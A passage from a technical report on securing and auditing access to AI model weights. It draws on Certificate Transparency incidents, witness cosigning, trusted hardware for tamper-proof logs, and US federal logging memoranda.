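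In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) summarised the rules that Chrome and Apple applied. A certificate needed two to five SCTs, depending on how long it was valid, from logs that were approved when they signed them. At least one SCT had to come from a log that was still approved when the browser checked.

A log could sign an SCT and never add the certificate. To catch this, Google audits SCTs from certificates that Chrome users encounter (Hardenize). Chrome's own monitor also checks inclusion and consistency in near real time, and Chrome's engineers aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours (Acer, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, 2025). A guideline quoted in the mailing-list thread *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* (2025) encourages struggling operators to prioritize entries they have already promised to add over new submissions. An overloaded log of weight access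 should likewise stop issuing receipts before it falls behind on the entries it has already accepted.

### What the logs caught and what their readers missed

In 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it as a test. Google could recognise the certificate as false because it knew which ones it had ordered. Ayer credits CT with exposing several authorities that browsers then stopped trusting.

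The system worked much less well for Cloudflare, which runs a public service for looking up domain names at the internet address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. All twelve went into public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when its staff saw a message on a public mailing list after overlooking two private reports. In that message, *Incident Report*, Zhang (2025) pointed out that three of the certificates were still valid.

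Cloudflare operates CT logs and sells customers a service that includes alerts about false certificates. By its own account, it failed to protect itself because its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, its filters could not handle the number of legitimate certificates, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because the alerts were so noisy. A company with the skill and motive to look for false certificates in its own name can therefore still miss them for a year and a half.

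Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this, but it found no evidence of misuse. It also called the discovery lucky, because most programs that look up domain names do not require certificates to be logged. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and some of those programs would still have accepted them. The rules have since tightened for some certificate authorities. DigiCert, citing Chrome's requirements, announced that it would log every public website certificate, including test certificates, from June 2026.

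### A log that one bit ruined

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. The top hash it computed did not match the one DigiCert had signed for a log of that size. An operator who altered an entry to hide a false certificate would cause the same mismatch.

Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. He computed the entry's correct hash, flipped each bit of the hash in turn, and found that one of the resulting hashes was in the tree. DigiCert confirmed that a bit had changed before it signed the tree head. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, reported no evidence that DigiCert was to blame and noted that faulty hardware or cosmic rays can cause such errors.

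If somebody had replaced the entry with a different one, about half the bits of its hash would have differed from the hash in the tree. Only 256 of the 2^256 possible hashes differ from a given hash by exactly one bit, so the chance of a one-bit difference would have been 1 in 2^248. Ayer's test therefore all but rules out a replaced entry, though a saboteur could still have flipped the bit on purpose to make the log unusable.

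DigiCert could not repair the log because it had already published the signed tree head, and nobody can feasibly find an entry that produces the faulty hash. Chrome retired the log that July. Website visitors noticed nothing, because each certificate also had an SCT from at least one other log. Seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022 without affecting visitors. In *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced the retirement of another log after unrecoverable errors.

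If a developer keeps only one log of weight access, a bit error on the night of a suspected theft would look like a cover-up. The developer can reduce this risk by sending every entry to two logs on separate hardware and having a second machine recompute each top hash before anyone signs it. If one log is still damaged, the developer can close it and start another, using the intact log as evidence for the affected period.

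### Split views and gossip

A dishonest operator can show two versions of a log to different readers, which is known as a split view. For example, a developer could show its own reviewers a log that includes group 212's load at 03:10 and show government investigators one that omits it. Each version would have its own tree heads, and all inclusion and consistency proofs within each version would pass. The readers would discover the deception only by comparing tree heads.

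CT's designers expected readers to make such comparisons by passing tree heads to one another, a method called gossip. Browsers never adopted it widely. A browser that passes on the SCTs it has seen reveals which websites its user visited, and gossip needs a channel that the log's operator cannot block. Brorsson and colleagues consider this workable for CT but hopeless for messaging services, where a billion users might have to compare codes in person. They say people have detected several split views in CT logs.

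Brorsson and colleagues also describe a simpler arrangement at WhatsApp, which logs its users' encryption keys and puts the log's published state in Amazon storage with a five-year retention period. The researchers object that readers then depend on a single third party.

Gossip would be easier for a log of weight access because it has few readers. Half a dozen reviewers and auditors could compare tree heads by email every day. But the person who most needs assurance may be an investigator appointed a year after the theft, who could not have taken part in those comparisons.

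### How a witness cosigns

An independent witness countersigns each tree head after checking that the log has only been appended to. An investigator who trusts the witnesses can check their signatures years later. Sigsum, a project that designs transparency logs, calls its version of this method proactive gossip because witnesses check the tree head before a reader relies on it.

*Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a public specification, sets out the exchange:

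1. The log sends the witness a new signed tree head, the size of the last tree that the witness cosigned, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and confirms that the old size matches its own record.
3. It verifies the consistency proof. If the old and new trees are the same size, it checks that their top hashes are identical.
4. It saves the new tree head and returns a signature that includes the time.

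The witness has to compare and save tree heads in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could leave an older tree head on record, and the log could obtain a second signature for a different continuation of it.

A witness stores only the latest tree head for each log, so it takes few resources to run. For an investigation, somebody also has to keep the earlier tree heads, because the latest one cannot prove that an entry was already in the log on a particular night. At one tree head a minute and 500 bytes each, including cosignatures, 30 months of tree heads would take up about 660 MB, which both the developer and an outside auditor can easily store.

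A log's operator could also hide recent entries by giving a reader an old but genuine tree head. The reader can detect this by checking the times on the cosignatures. *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda's guide to building a logged directory of encryption keys, notes that his original code lacked this check and that adding it took about 15 lines.

### How many witnesses to require

A reader has to decide how many cosignatures to demand. Suppose there are n witnesses, the reader requires k of them, and f are dishonest and will sign anything. To create a split view, the operator needs k cosignatures on each version, or 2k altogether. An honest witness signs only one version, while a dishonest one signs both, so the operator can collect at most

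`(n − f) + 2f = n + f`

The attack fails if 2k is greater than n + f. Dishonest witnesses might instead refuse to sign, so the log can keep working only if k is no more than n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3f, so tolerating one dishonest witness requires at least four witnesses in total.

Möller, in a message to Sigsum's mailing list, calculated the smallest k that is safe even if only k of the witnesses are honest:

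| Witnesses (n) | Smallest safe k | Witnesses that can be dishonest or offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |

Requiring cosignatures from a simple majority of witnesses can fail to stop an operator from presenting two versions of the log. If a reader requires 5 of 8 witnesses and two are dishonest, the operator can show one version to three honest witnesses and the other to the remaining three. The two dishonest witnesses sign both, so each version has five cosignatures.

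Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses, run by a Google team, the VPN company Mullvad and his own organisation, Geomys. The log keeps working if one witness is offline, but one dishonest witness is enough to allow a split view. Geomys also runs the directory, so it could deceive readers by showing Google one version and Mullvad another, then signing both. That may be acceptable for a demonstration, but a developer should not count its own witness towards the k required.

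Different readers can require different numbers of cosignatures. In Valsorda's example, ordinary users require them from 3 of 10 witness operators, while monitors require 8. Since 3 + 8 is greater than 10, at least one operator must have signed for both, and an honest operator would not have signed two versions. To allow for one dishonest operator, the monitors would need 9. Similarly, a developer's KMS could release keys with cosignatures from 3 of 5 witnesses, while auditors later require 4. At least two witnesses would have signed for both, so one dishonest witness could not deceive them.

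### Logs and witnesses in 2026

The newer "static" design has made public logs easier to run. It stores a log as files that ordinary web servers and caches can deliver, so a specialised server doesn't have to compute each answer. After a year's trial, Let's Encrypt (2025), a non-profit certificate authority, reported that the design made large, reliable logs possible with comparatively modest resources. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, said Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026. By November 2025 Chrome had approved static logs from three operators, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed that Chrome stop requiring every certificate to have an SCT from an older log.

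A further change, Merkle Tree Certificates, would merge each certificate with its log entry. Let's Encrypt explains that a certificate could not exist outside the log's Merkle tree, so there would be no separate promise to log it that an operator could break. Cloudflare and Chrome are testing the design on real internet traffic.

Some programs already check logs for purposes other than website certificates before they act. Google runs a checksum database for the Go programming language, which records the hash of each package version that Google's download service has seen. Go's download command verifies an inclusion proof for every package it fetches. Apple has a similar rule for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from iPhones and other devices, where a device sends data only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log. That log records software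 versions but not each time a server handles someone's data.

Witnesses are at an earlier stage. In October 2025, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a new version of a widely used log of software signatures, with witness support to follow soon. Sigstore's release notes of 10 November list witness support as enabled. A public Witness Network now maintains a list of logs that its members cosign. But in April 2026, according to Transparency.dev, Google's witness team was still preparing its production witness and warned against relying on its development one. A developer could test its log with public witnesses now, but it would want contracts that guarantee the service before relying on them for a log of weight access.

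### Who could witness a log of weight access

The best group of witnesses is one whose members have different interests and different computer systems. A developer might consider these four:

| Witness | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | It already handles traffic to the weights, so it would learn little new | An intruder inside the provider might reach the weights and the witness |
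| Auditing firm | A contract can bind it to secrecy | The developer pays it |
| Government institute | Officials investigating a theft would trust it | Foreign customers and governments might not |
| Rival developer | It has little reason to help hide a theft | It could profit from what it learns |

If readers require three of these four witnesses, the log can tolerate any one of them being dishonest or offline. But if the auditor runs its witness on the cloud provider's machines, an intruder there could control two of them, and the policy would no longer prevent a split view.

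Under the witness protocol, all four would learn the log's size and when it grew, but would receive no entries. In the running example, the log averages 694 new entries a minute, but gains about 100,000 a minute when a release makes all 500 groups reload within ten minutes. A rival acting as witness could therefore spot releases, as it could from frequently published tree heads, and could estimate the number of serving groups if it guessed how many pieces the file had. A government institute would learn the same facts but have less use for them. The counts would not reveal a theft, because 2,000 extra reads over half an hour would add fewer than 70 entries a minute.

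The developer could hide the pattern with dummy entries, but matching the peak rate all day would take 144 million entries, or 72 GB of records. A method that needs fewer entries is to keep a second log and add a salted hash of the main log's current tree head to it every minute. The witnesses cosign only the second log, which always grows by 1,440 entries a day. Because they no longer check that the main log is append-only, an auditor with access to its tree heads has to verify its consistency proofs. If the developer rewrites the main log, the auditor will find two inconsistent tree heads.

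### What would refuse an unlogged access

Browsers make CT effective by rejecting certificates without SCTs, which makes those certificates useless for most attacks on websites. A KMS can have the same effect for encrypted weights by refusing to release a key without a log receipt. But the receipt is only a statement signed with the log's key, so anyone who stole that key could forge one. DigiCert (2020) shut down a CT log after finding that an intruder might have obtained the log's signing key through a software flaw.

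For stronger evidence, the KMS can require an inclusion proof and a tree head with k cosignatures. A thief with the log's key would then need to get the witnesses to cosign a false tree head. If the thief succeeded, the witnesses would refuse the developer's next genuine tree head because it would be inconsistent with the false one, and this would alert the developer to a problem.

Waiting for witnesses would hardly slow a 2 TB load. Valsorda puts the extra delay at under a second, and Sigstore's log takes a few seconds because it batches requests. A bigger concern is that if too many witnesses were offline, no group could load the weights. The developer could let approved serving machines proceed with a receipt alone and stop all further releases if the cosigned proof did not follow within a minute. But a thief using one of those machines could get the key to the whole file in that minute.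 Engineers' reads and exports to new locations are rarer and riskier, so they should wait for the proof.

A KMS is a less independent check than a browser. Browser makers are separate from certificate authorities, and their software checks certificates on billions of devices. The KMS usually belongs to the developer, and anyone who controls it can remove the check. An outside organisation that held one share of the key could enforce the rule independently, but every load of the weights would then depend on that organisation. No key service can stop a thief from using an unencrypted copy, just as programs that did not check for logging would have accepted an unlogged certificate for 1.1.1.1.

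### Who looks for their own entries

Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking that a log's operator is behaving correctly from checking the entries for evidence of wrongdoing. It warns that people often check only the operator and believe they have finished. In Certificate Transparency, domain owners can check the entries because they are public and each owner knows which certificates it ordered. Outsiders can't do the same for weight access, because the entries are secret and outsiders don't know which reads should have happened. A witness will cosign a tree head that includes an unexplained load of the weights just as it would any other.

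The nearest equivalent to a domain owner is the employee whose credentials were used for a read. The developer could send every engineer a daily list of the reads made with their credentials, and an engineer who was asleep at 03:10 would recognise that a read at that time wasn't theirs. The list has to be complete and come from the cosigned log, or an intruder could leave out their own reads.

Valsorda's directory labels each entry with the output of a verifiable random function, which works like a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check. The developer could label log entries by employee in the same way. An engineer would receive the label for their own name, with proof that it was correct, and search the log for every entry that had it. The other labels would not reveal anyone's name, though a reader could count how often each one appeared. In the running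 example, a day's labels at 64 bytes each would take up 64 MB, which a program on the engineer's laptop could search in seconds.

Most reads in the example come from serving groups, and nobody remembers whether a machine was supposed to restart at 03:10. The developer can make an employee responsible for each group, but that person would have to check the reads against restart and release records. Cloudflare faced a similar task with its certificates and never turned on alerts for some of its domains.

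## Hardware that protects the log from its own machine

Witnesses can check that a log has only grown, but they cosign whatever entries the log service gives them. An intruder with full control of the machine that writes the log can delete entries still in its memory, use its signing key and invent new entries. *Custos* (Paccagnella, 2020), a talk on a logging system, places log tampering immediately after the step in which an intruder gains administrator rights. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a press report that investigators found signs of log tampering in 72 per cent of attacks.

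An intruder on a serving machine can reach only that machine's own kernel records, because the gateway and the KMS keep their logs elsewhere. The damage is much greater if the intruder takes over the gateway, the KMS or the log service. Software sealing can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent it, and RAND has called for hardware protection of logs. A developer has four main options:

| Hardware | What goes in | What comes out | What an auditor has to trust |
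|---|---|---|---|
| Security chip (TPM) | Hashes of software or log entries | A signed summary of those hashes, and a counter value | The chip, and the software that chooses what to hash |
| Logger inside a TEE | Entries from the operating system | Sealed or signed entries | The processor, the logger's code, and the operating system until the break-in |
| Separate audit device | Entries from the operating system | Stored entries that the machine cannot change | The device, its administrator, and the operating system until the break-in |
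| Hardware security module | Requests to use a key | The result, and the module's own record of each use | The module and its administrators |

Except for the hardware security module, all of these depend on the operating system to supply the entries. Hardware can preserve what a machine recorded before a break-in, but an intruder who controls the operating system can then send the hardware false entries or stop sending entries.

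### Measurements and counters in a security chip

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor, either a separate chip or a function built into the main processor. According to Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, it has 24 registers for measurements, called PCRs. Software cannot write a value into a PCR directly and can only "extend" it:

`PCR = H(PCR || data)`

The calculation is the same as in a hash chain, but the latest value stays inside the chip. In the earlier toy log, an intruder changed group 212 to 221 and replaced the last hash, 56, with 49. A PCR would still contain 56. The intruder could extend it further but could not set it to 49.

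To check the log, an auditor sends the TPM a random number. The TPM returns a "quote", a signed statement of its PCR values that includes this number, so an intruder cannot pass off an old quote as a new one (*Peacock*, 2026). The TPM has too little memory for the log, so the machine stores the entries. The auditor recomputes the PCR values from those entries and compares them with the quote.

Restarting the machine normally clears these registers. An intruder could restart it and extend the empty PCR with a forged log, so the auditor also needs a quote from before the restart, stored somewhere else. TPMs also have counters that survive restarts and can only go up. If the log service raises a counter every minute and writes the new value into the log, an auditor will notice if someone removes entries from the end. The counter does not reveal a log rewritten with the correct counter values.

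Developers more often use a TPM to record which software started a machine. Each component hashes the next one before handing over control. The TPM can then sign a report of these hashes, called a quote, to show that the machine loaded the approved logging software. But if an intruder takes over the kernel after startup, the hashes don't change.

Even the start-up measurements may be incomplete. Replaying the list of measurements shows that it matches the quote, but not that every component measured the next one. Lacko and Švenda tested this by intercepting all the traffic between virtual machines and a software TPM. They compared Linux systems using 2020 to 2025 versions of systemd, the program that starts most Linux services. They found undocumented changes in behaviour, and inconsistent measurements that prevented reliable remote attestation on some systems. A developer whose KMS relies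 on such measurements has to test them with every software update, because a routine update could otherwise leave serving groups unable to get their keys.

A TPM can also refuse to use a key unless a PCR has a particular value, so software can require logging before decryption even on a machine with no network connection. *Pasture* (Kotla, Rodeheffer and colleagues, 2012) is a library that uses commodity trusted hardware to ensure that users who open a file offline cannot deny it without failing an audit. A user who has not opened a file can also prove this and permanently give up the ability to open it. This would suit customers who run models on their own premises, who could return an unused encrypted copy with proof that nobody had opened it there.

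### A logger inside a TEE

Separate TPM chips cannot directly run a logging program (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017), but a TEE can. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) describes a logger that uses a TEE to make its log tamper-evident. The logger keeps its secret key in an enclave, where an intruder who controls the operating system cannot read it. *PDRIMA* (2025) applies a similar idea to TrustZone, an Arm processor feature that isolates a secure part of the system from the ordinary operating system. *PDRIMA* keeps a hash-chained log of measurements and summarises them in four virtual PCRs, which a remote verifier can check.

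The enclave protects the key better than it protects the entries. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) notes that the main TEEs on Intel and AMD processors (SGX, TDX and SEV) protect confidentiality and integrity but not availability. The operating system, or the hypervisor that runs virtual machines, still controls the disks and the power, so an intruder can delete the logger's output or switch the machine off before the output reaches a disk. Ahmad and his co-authors say that Custos guarantees survival only for entries at least 10 seconds old.

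A TEE logger also has to check that its saved state is current. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, warns that somebody can roll protected software back to a genuine but outdated state. Suppose a logger saves its state at 03:00 and records group 212's extra load at 03:10. An intruder could stop the logger, restart it from the 03:00 state and have it sign a different continuation without the load. The logger can detect this if it compares its state with a TPM counter when it starts. A witness would also refuse the second version if it had already cosigned a tree head that covered the load.

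The log service is probably the best program for a developer to run in a TEE. The KMS could then use remote attestation to check that approved software signs the receipts, and the machine's administrators could not copy the signing key.

### HardLog and the separate device

HardLog, a system by Ahmad and colleagues, sends log entries to a small computer with its own storage. The prototype cost $120 and connects to the monitored machine by USB. The small computer adds new entries to the end of its log and never changes old ones. Only an administrator with the right cryptographic key can delete entries. The administrator's commands pass through the monitored machine over an encrypted connection, so an intruder there can block but not forge them.

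The threat model is a remote attacker who starts with an ordinary account and exploits an operating system flaw to take full control. The machine must be uncompromised until then. Physical attacks are out of scope.

HardLog does not wait for the device to confirm every entry, because that would slow the machine too much. It classifies 11 system calls (programs' requests to the kernel) as critical, mostly those that start programs or change permissions. The machine pauses each critical call until the device has confirmed receipt of that entry and everything before it. Another 33 calls, including file reads and network traffic, proceed at once while their entries wait in a buffer. The longest wait is

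`d = 2t + c`

where t is the time needed to send a full buffer and c is a small fixed delay for interrupting other work. The factor of two covers an entry that arrives just after the machine has started sending the previous batch. With a 1 MB buffer, t is about 6 milliseconds. The researchers flooded the system with entries 1,000 times, and no entry waited longer than 15 milliseconds.

HardLog increased running time by an average of 6.3 per cent across eight common programs, compared with 9.5 per cent for Linux's standard audit system. Redis, a database that produced about 313,000 log entries a second, was affected most and ran 48 per cent slower.

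When the device is nearly full, the machine pauses any program that would create another entry. This preserves the evidence, but an intruder could stop a service by generating enough entries to nearly fill the device. Ahmad and his co-authors suggest limiting how many events each program may cause per second, but they did not build this.

HardLog's default settings do not suit weights because they treat opening a weight file as non-critical. A developer could classify the open call as critical for directories that hold weights. Emptying a full 1 MB buffer took 5.9 milliseconds, so pausing to empty it at each of the 2,000 pieces in the running example would add at most about 12 seconds to a load. HardLog is still a research prototype, and the code Ahmad and colleagues published has been read-only since August 2025.

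### OmniLog and the monitor beneath the operating system

Gandhi and colleagues, including all three who wrote the HardLog paper, later argued that 15 milliseconds is too long, because a simple attack on their own test machine overwrote a log buffer in about 5 milliseconds. They also compared seven sets of common audit rules with 164 published exploits for Linux flaws. The best set would have recorded only 15.4 per cent of an exploit's system calls on average, and five of the sets would each have recorded nothing for more than 40 per cent of the exploits.

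Their system, OmniLog, records every system call and secures each entry before the call runs. It relies on a monitor that has more control over the processor than the operating system does, using TrustZone on Arm and virtualisation on Intel processors:

1. A program makes a system call, and the operating system creates an entry for it.
2. The operating system pauses the call and passes the entry to the monitor.
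3. The monitor copies the entry into memory that the operating system cannot change.
4. The call proceeds.
5. A second protected component later writes the entry to a disk that the operating system cannot access.

The monitor also intercepts commands to restart or shut down the machine, so an intruder cannot use them to erase the entries in memory. The threat model is again a remote attacker, and an auditor has to trust the processor, the monitor and the people who set up the machine.

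OmniLog increased running time by an average of 3.2 per cent on Arm and 3.6 per cent on Intel, despite logging far more than HardLog. Much of the reduction in overhead came from compact entries of about 55 to 68 bytes, compared with more than 300 for Linux's standard system. The Intel figure excludes the overhead of virtualisation, because the researchers ran the programs inside a virtual machine both with and without logging. A company that does not already use virtualisation would have to add that overhead. The Intel prototype also depended on a full-featured hypervisor, in which one serious flaw could expose the log. Neither prototype let an administrator retrieve the entries.

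### Pausing for each entry or accepting a gap

In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar tested available exploits for three recent Linux flaws, and all of them finished within 15 milliseconds. This supports the case against HardLog's buffer but is not conclusive, because Ahmad and his co-authors had argued in 2022 that most real attackers take control at a critical call, when the machine has just sent all its entries to the device.

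Mishra and Sekar object that HardLog and OmniLog need special hardware, which makes them hard to deploy. Their own system, WinSeal, runs on standard Linux and sends entries to a remote server as quickly as possible. The three systems compare as follows:

| System | Where the entries go | Longest unprotected interval | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardLog | Separate device | None for critical calls, 15 ms for others | 6.3% |
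| OmniLog | Protected memory, then disk | None | 3.2% on Arm, 3.6% on Intel |
| WinSeal | Remote server | Under 10 ms with a good connection | 9.5%, or 15% with sealing |

The slowdowns are not directly comparable because each team chose its own tests, and Mishra and Sekar's made unusually heavy use of system calls. Zhao and colleagues also say that hardware designs greatly reduce speed. OmniLog's results contradict this for most programs, although its developers measured their own system.

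In the running example, suppose a serving group reads the 2 TB file 1 megabyte at a time, which takes two million reads. HardLog reports that sending one small message by USB took 90 microseconds. If the reads ran one at a time and each waited for the device, the load would take about three minutes longer. OmniLog took about 6,300 processor cycles per call on Intel, or one to two microseconds, which would add two to four seconds.

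A 15-millisecond gap exposes very little of the weight file, because a connection of 10 gigabits per second carries only about 19 megabytes in that time, less than 0.001 per cent of the file. But the gap could hide the break-in itself, and the intruder could then switch off the machine's kernel records and take as long as needed to copy the file. A developer can accept a gap of a few milliseconds for those records if the gateway and the KMS also log the access, though key releases should still wait for a receipt.

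### A hardware security module's own record

If the master key never leaves a hardware security module, the KMS must call the module to unwrap a data key, so the module can keep a record that does not depend on the KMS software. For each operation, it might record the key, the time and the account, then sign the entry or add it to a hash chain. An auditor can compare this record with the KMS log. If the module recorded 501 unwrapping operations and the KMS logged 500, somebody obtained a data key without the KMS logging it.

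TPMs have a simple version of this feature. *Auditing TPM Commands*, by Arthur and Challener, explains that a TPM can add a hash of each command and its response to an "audit digest". The host computer keeps the full list of commands, and an auditor checks that list against a signed copy of the digest from the TPM. An intruder on the host can delete the list but cannot produce a shorter one that matches the digest.

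A module's memory is limited, so another machine has to collect its entries regularly. A module with room for 10,000 entries would fill up in 20 days at one key request per load, but in under 15 minutes if every piece had its own key. When the memory is full, the module must either overwrite old entries or refuse further requests. Refusing is safer for the weights, although an intruder could then stop new loads by flooding the module with requests.

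The module's record also contains less detail than the KMS log. The KMS makes every request on behalf of the serving groups, so the module records only the KMS's account, not whether the request was for group 212 or group 213. The module's administrators may also be able to turn auditing off or reset the module, so those actions should require two people. With a cloud KMS, the provider runs the modules, and the developer would need the provider's agreement to compare the modules' records with its own log.

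### AI accelerators

Serving machines decrypt the weights for use on accelerators, the chips that do most of an AI model's arithmetic, so the accelerators need protection as well as the main processor. In confidential-computing mode, current NVIDIA accelerators can sign a report containing their identity and measurements of their firmware and settings. A KMS can require this report, along with an attestation from the main processor, before it releases a key. Because the report describes the chip's state and doesn't show which programs later read the weights, it supplements the access log but cannot replace it.

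Thiergart and colleagues note in their March 2026 draft standard that memory isolation and code verification on Blackwell, a generation of NVIDIA accelerators, depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor. If an intruder defeats that TEE, a genuine report from the accelerator gives little assurance that the weights are safe. The draft calls for accelerators that can block the host's access to their memory regardless of what software the host runs. Weights would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt them. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does not require users to trust the main processor, but the draft warns that hardware features take years to develop. Developers therefore have to press chip makers for them while new chips are still being designed.

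### Physical access and forged attestations

Thiergart and colleagues also note that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs in Intel and AMD processors that require physical access to the machine, named TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM. Between them, the attacks undermined the secrecy of protected data and the reliability of attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. That is accurate, but the risk remains for a developer that rents space in someone else's data centre, where technicians handle the machines. TPMs have similar weaknesses. Lacko and Švenda cite work in which attackers with physical access reset a TPM chip and gave it fabricated measurements.

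A forged attestation could make a theft look routine. Suppose a thief forges one for the approved serving software and requests the data key. The KMS releases the key and records the correct software hash, so the entry looks like the other 500 that day. A decryption without an attestation would have prompted an investigation. An investigator could still notice that no restart explains the request. If the thief instead extracted the log service's signing key and rewrote the log, only tree heads held elsewhere would expose the change.

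The developer can make forgery harder by keeping a list of the processors it owns and having the KMS accept attestations only from those. A thief would then have to tamper with a listed machine, because a key extracted from a machine bought elsewhere would not work. The developer also needs records of who entered each machine room and opened each rack. If someone had unsupervised access to a machine, an investigator should treat its attestations from that point on as unverified claims.

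## Logging requirements for US agencies and for AI developers

Sealed entries, write-once storage and protective hardware help only if an organisation installs them on every relevant system and keeps them running. In 2021 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to collect and protect ordinary security logs. Two years later most agencies had not complied, and in 2026 the government replaced the order with a less demanding one. AI developers have had separate advice about logging access to weights since 2024.

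### SolarWinds

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023), a foreign attacker began a campaign in September 2019 that breached SolarWinds, whose software many agencies used to monitor their networks. The attacker hid code in an update to that software, and agencies installed it. After the campaign became public in December 2020, each affected agency had to find out which accounts the attacker had used and what it had read, up to 15 months earlier. An agency that had never collected the relevant records, or had deleted them after a few months, could not find out.

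Of the 23 civilian agencies GAO examined, 18 wrote reports on what they learned from the attack. Fourteen of those agencies concluded that they needed to act, for example by updating their policies on event logging, auditing or software patching. GAO groups these topics together, so its count does not show how many agencies lacked the logs they needed.

In May 2021 the president signed Executive Order 14028, which called for new rules on logging. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued them that August in memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*.

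### What M-21-31 required

OMB set four event logging (EL) tiers, with a deadline for each of the upper three:

| Tier | What an agency had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | Nothing (an agency stayed here if it missed any part of EL1) | None |
| EL1, basic | Keep the most important logs, protect them, and forward them to a central system | 27 August 2022 |
| EL2, intermediate | Add logs of intermediate importance and publish their format | 27 February 2023 |
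| EL3, advanced | Add all remaining logs and software that looks for unusual behaviour by users | 27 August 2023 |

The memorandum ranks logs from 0 to 3 by how useful they are for detecting attacks, with 0 the most useful. The top rank covers logins and credentials, network equipment, operating systems and cloud services. A developer would need many of the same cloud records for its weights, including reads of stored files, file hashes, changes to key management and changes to logging settings. OMB's "Audit the Auditor" item also required agencies to record changes to the rules that trigger alerts, so an intruder who changed a rule to silence an alert would leave a record.

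Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search them easily, and then for 18 months in cheaper cold storage. They had to keep complete copies of network traffic for only 72 hours.

OMB required each log entry to have a timestamp in a format that included milliseconds, taken from a GPS master clock where possible. Agencies could use public, unauthenticated time servers only as a last resort. Small clock errors matter when an investigator compares logs from different systems. In the running example, the scheduler restarts group 212 at 03:09 and the group loads the weights at 03:10. If the scheduler's clock ran two minutes fast, it would log the restart at 03:11, after the load that the restart caused, and an innocent load would look suspicious.

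OMB included log integrity in EL1, so an agency could not pass even the lowest tier without it. Agencies had to:

- copy current logs promptly to a central server or write-once media;
- check closed log files against stored hashes, both periodically and whenever someone opened them;
- record who viewed the logs and review those records;
- send an alert in near real time if logging stopped unexpectedly, and investigate the cause.

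These rules would expose a careless intruder who edited an old log file. They are weaker against someone who runs the logging system, because they do not specify where an agency must keep the hashes. They also let people modify log files if they have a job-related need. A log of weight access should not have that exception, because its entries never need editing.

### What agencies had achieved by August 2023

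GAO found that at the final deadline, three of the 23 agencies were at EL3, none at EL2, three at EL1 and 17 at EL0. The three that met the deadline were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. The Department of Homeland Security was at EL0, although it contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which OMB had told to advise the other agencies.

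The count understates the agencies' progress, because an agency could reach a tier only when all its systems had. One official told GAO that his agency had met 98 per cent of the EL1 requirements but still counted as EL0. Even so, few agencies expected to finish soon. Seven estimated that they would reach EL3 between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, and ten gave no updated date. One thought the work would take more than nine years unless it received enough money to hire contractors.

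Officials at 17 agencies cited a shortage of funding or other resources, and 17 agencies needed more storage. Twelve had technical problems such as old systems, and eight lacked staff. One agency was collecting over 7 terabytes of log data a day and estimated that full compliance would require 70. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited their success to the fact that both agencies had begun bringing scattered security operations together before the memorandum.

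An AI developer faces a smaller version of this task. The running example's million piece reads produce 0.5 GB of records a day, less than a ten-thousandth of the 70 terabytes the agency expected. A developer also has fewer old systems to connect if it keeps its weights in a few places. If researchers have copied weights onto dozens of clusters and workstations, the developer has much the same problem as the agencies, because it has to find each one and set up logging on it.

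### The replacement in 2026

OMB withdrew M-21-31 on 22 May 2026 in a new memorandum, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026). OMB credited the old rules with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but concluded that keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use was "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), agencies had also needed new tools, some using AI, to understand the data they had collected.

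The two memoranda differ most on retention, integrity and how they measure progress:

| | M-21-31 (2021) | M-26-14 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum retention | 12 months active, then 18 months cold, for most logs | Searchable for 6 months and retrievable for 12 |
| Hashing of logs | Part of the lowest passing tier | Part of Level 3 and above, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Measure of progress | One tier for the whole agency | Share of systems at each level |
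| Clocks | GPS, or an authenticated government time service | A traceable source reached by standard network time protocols |

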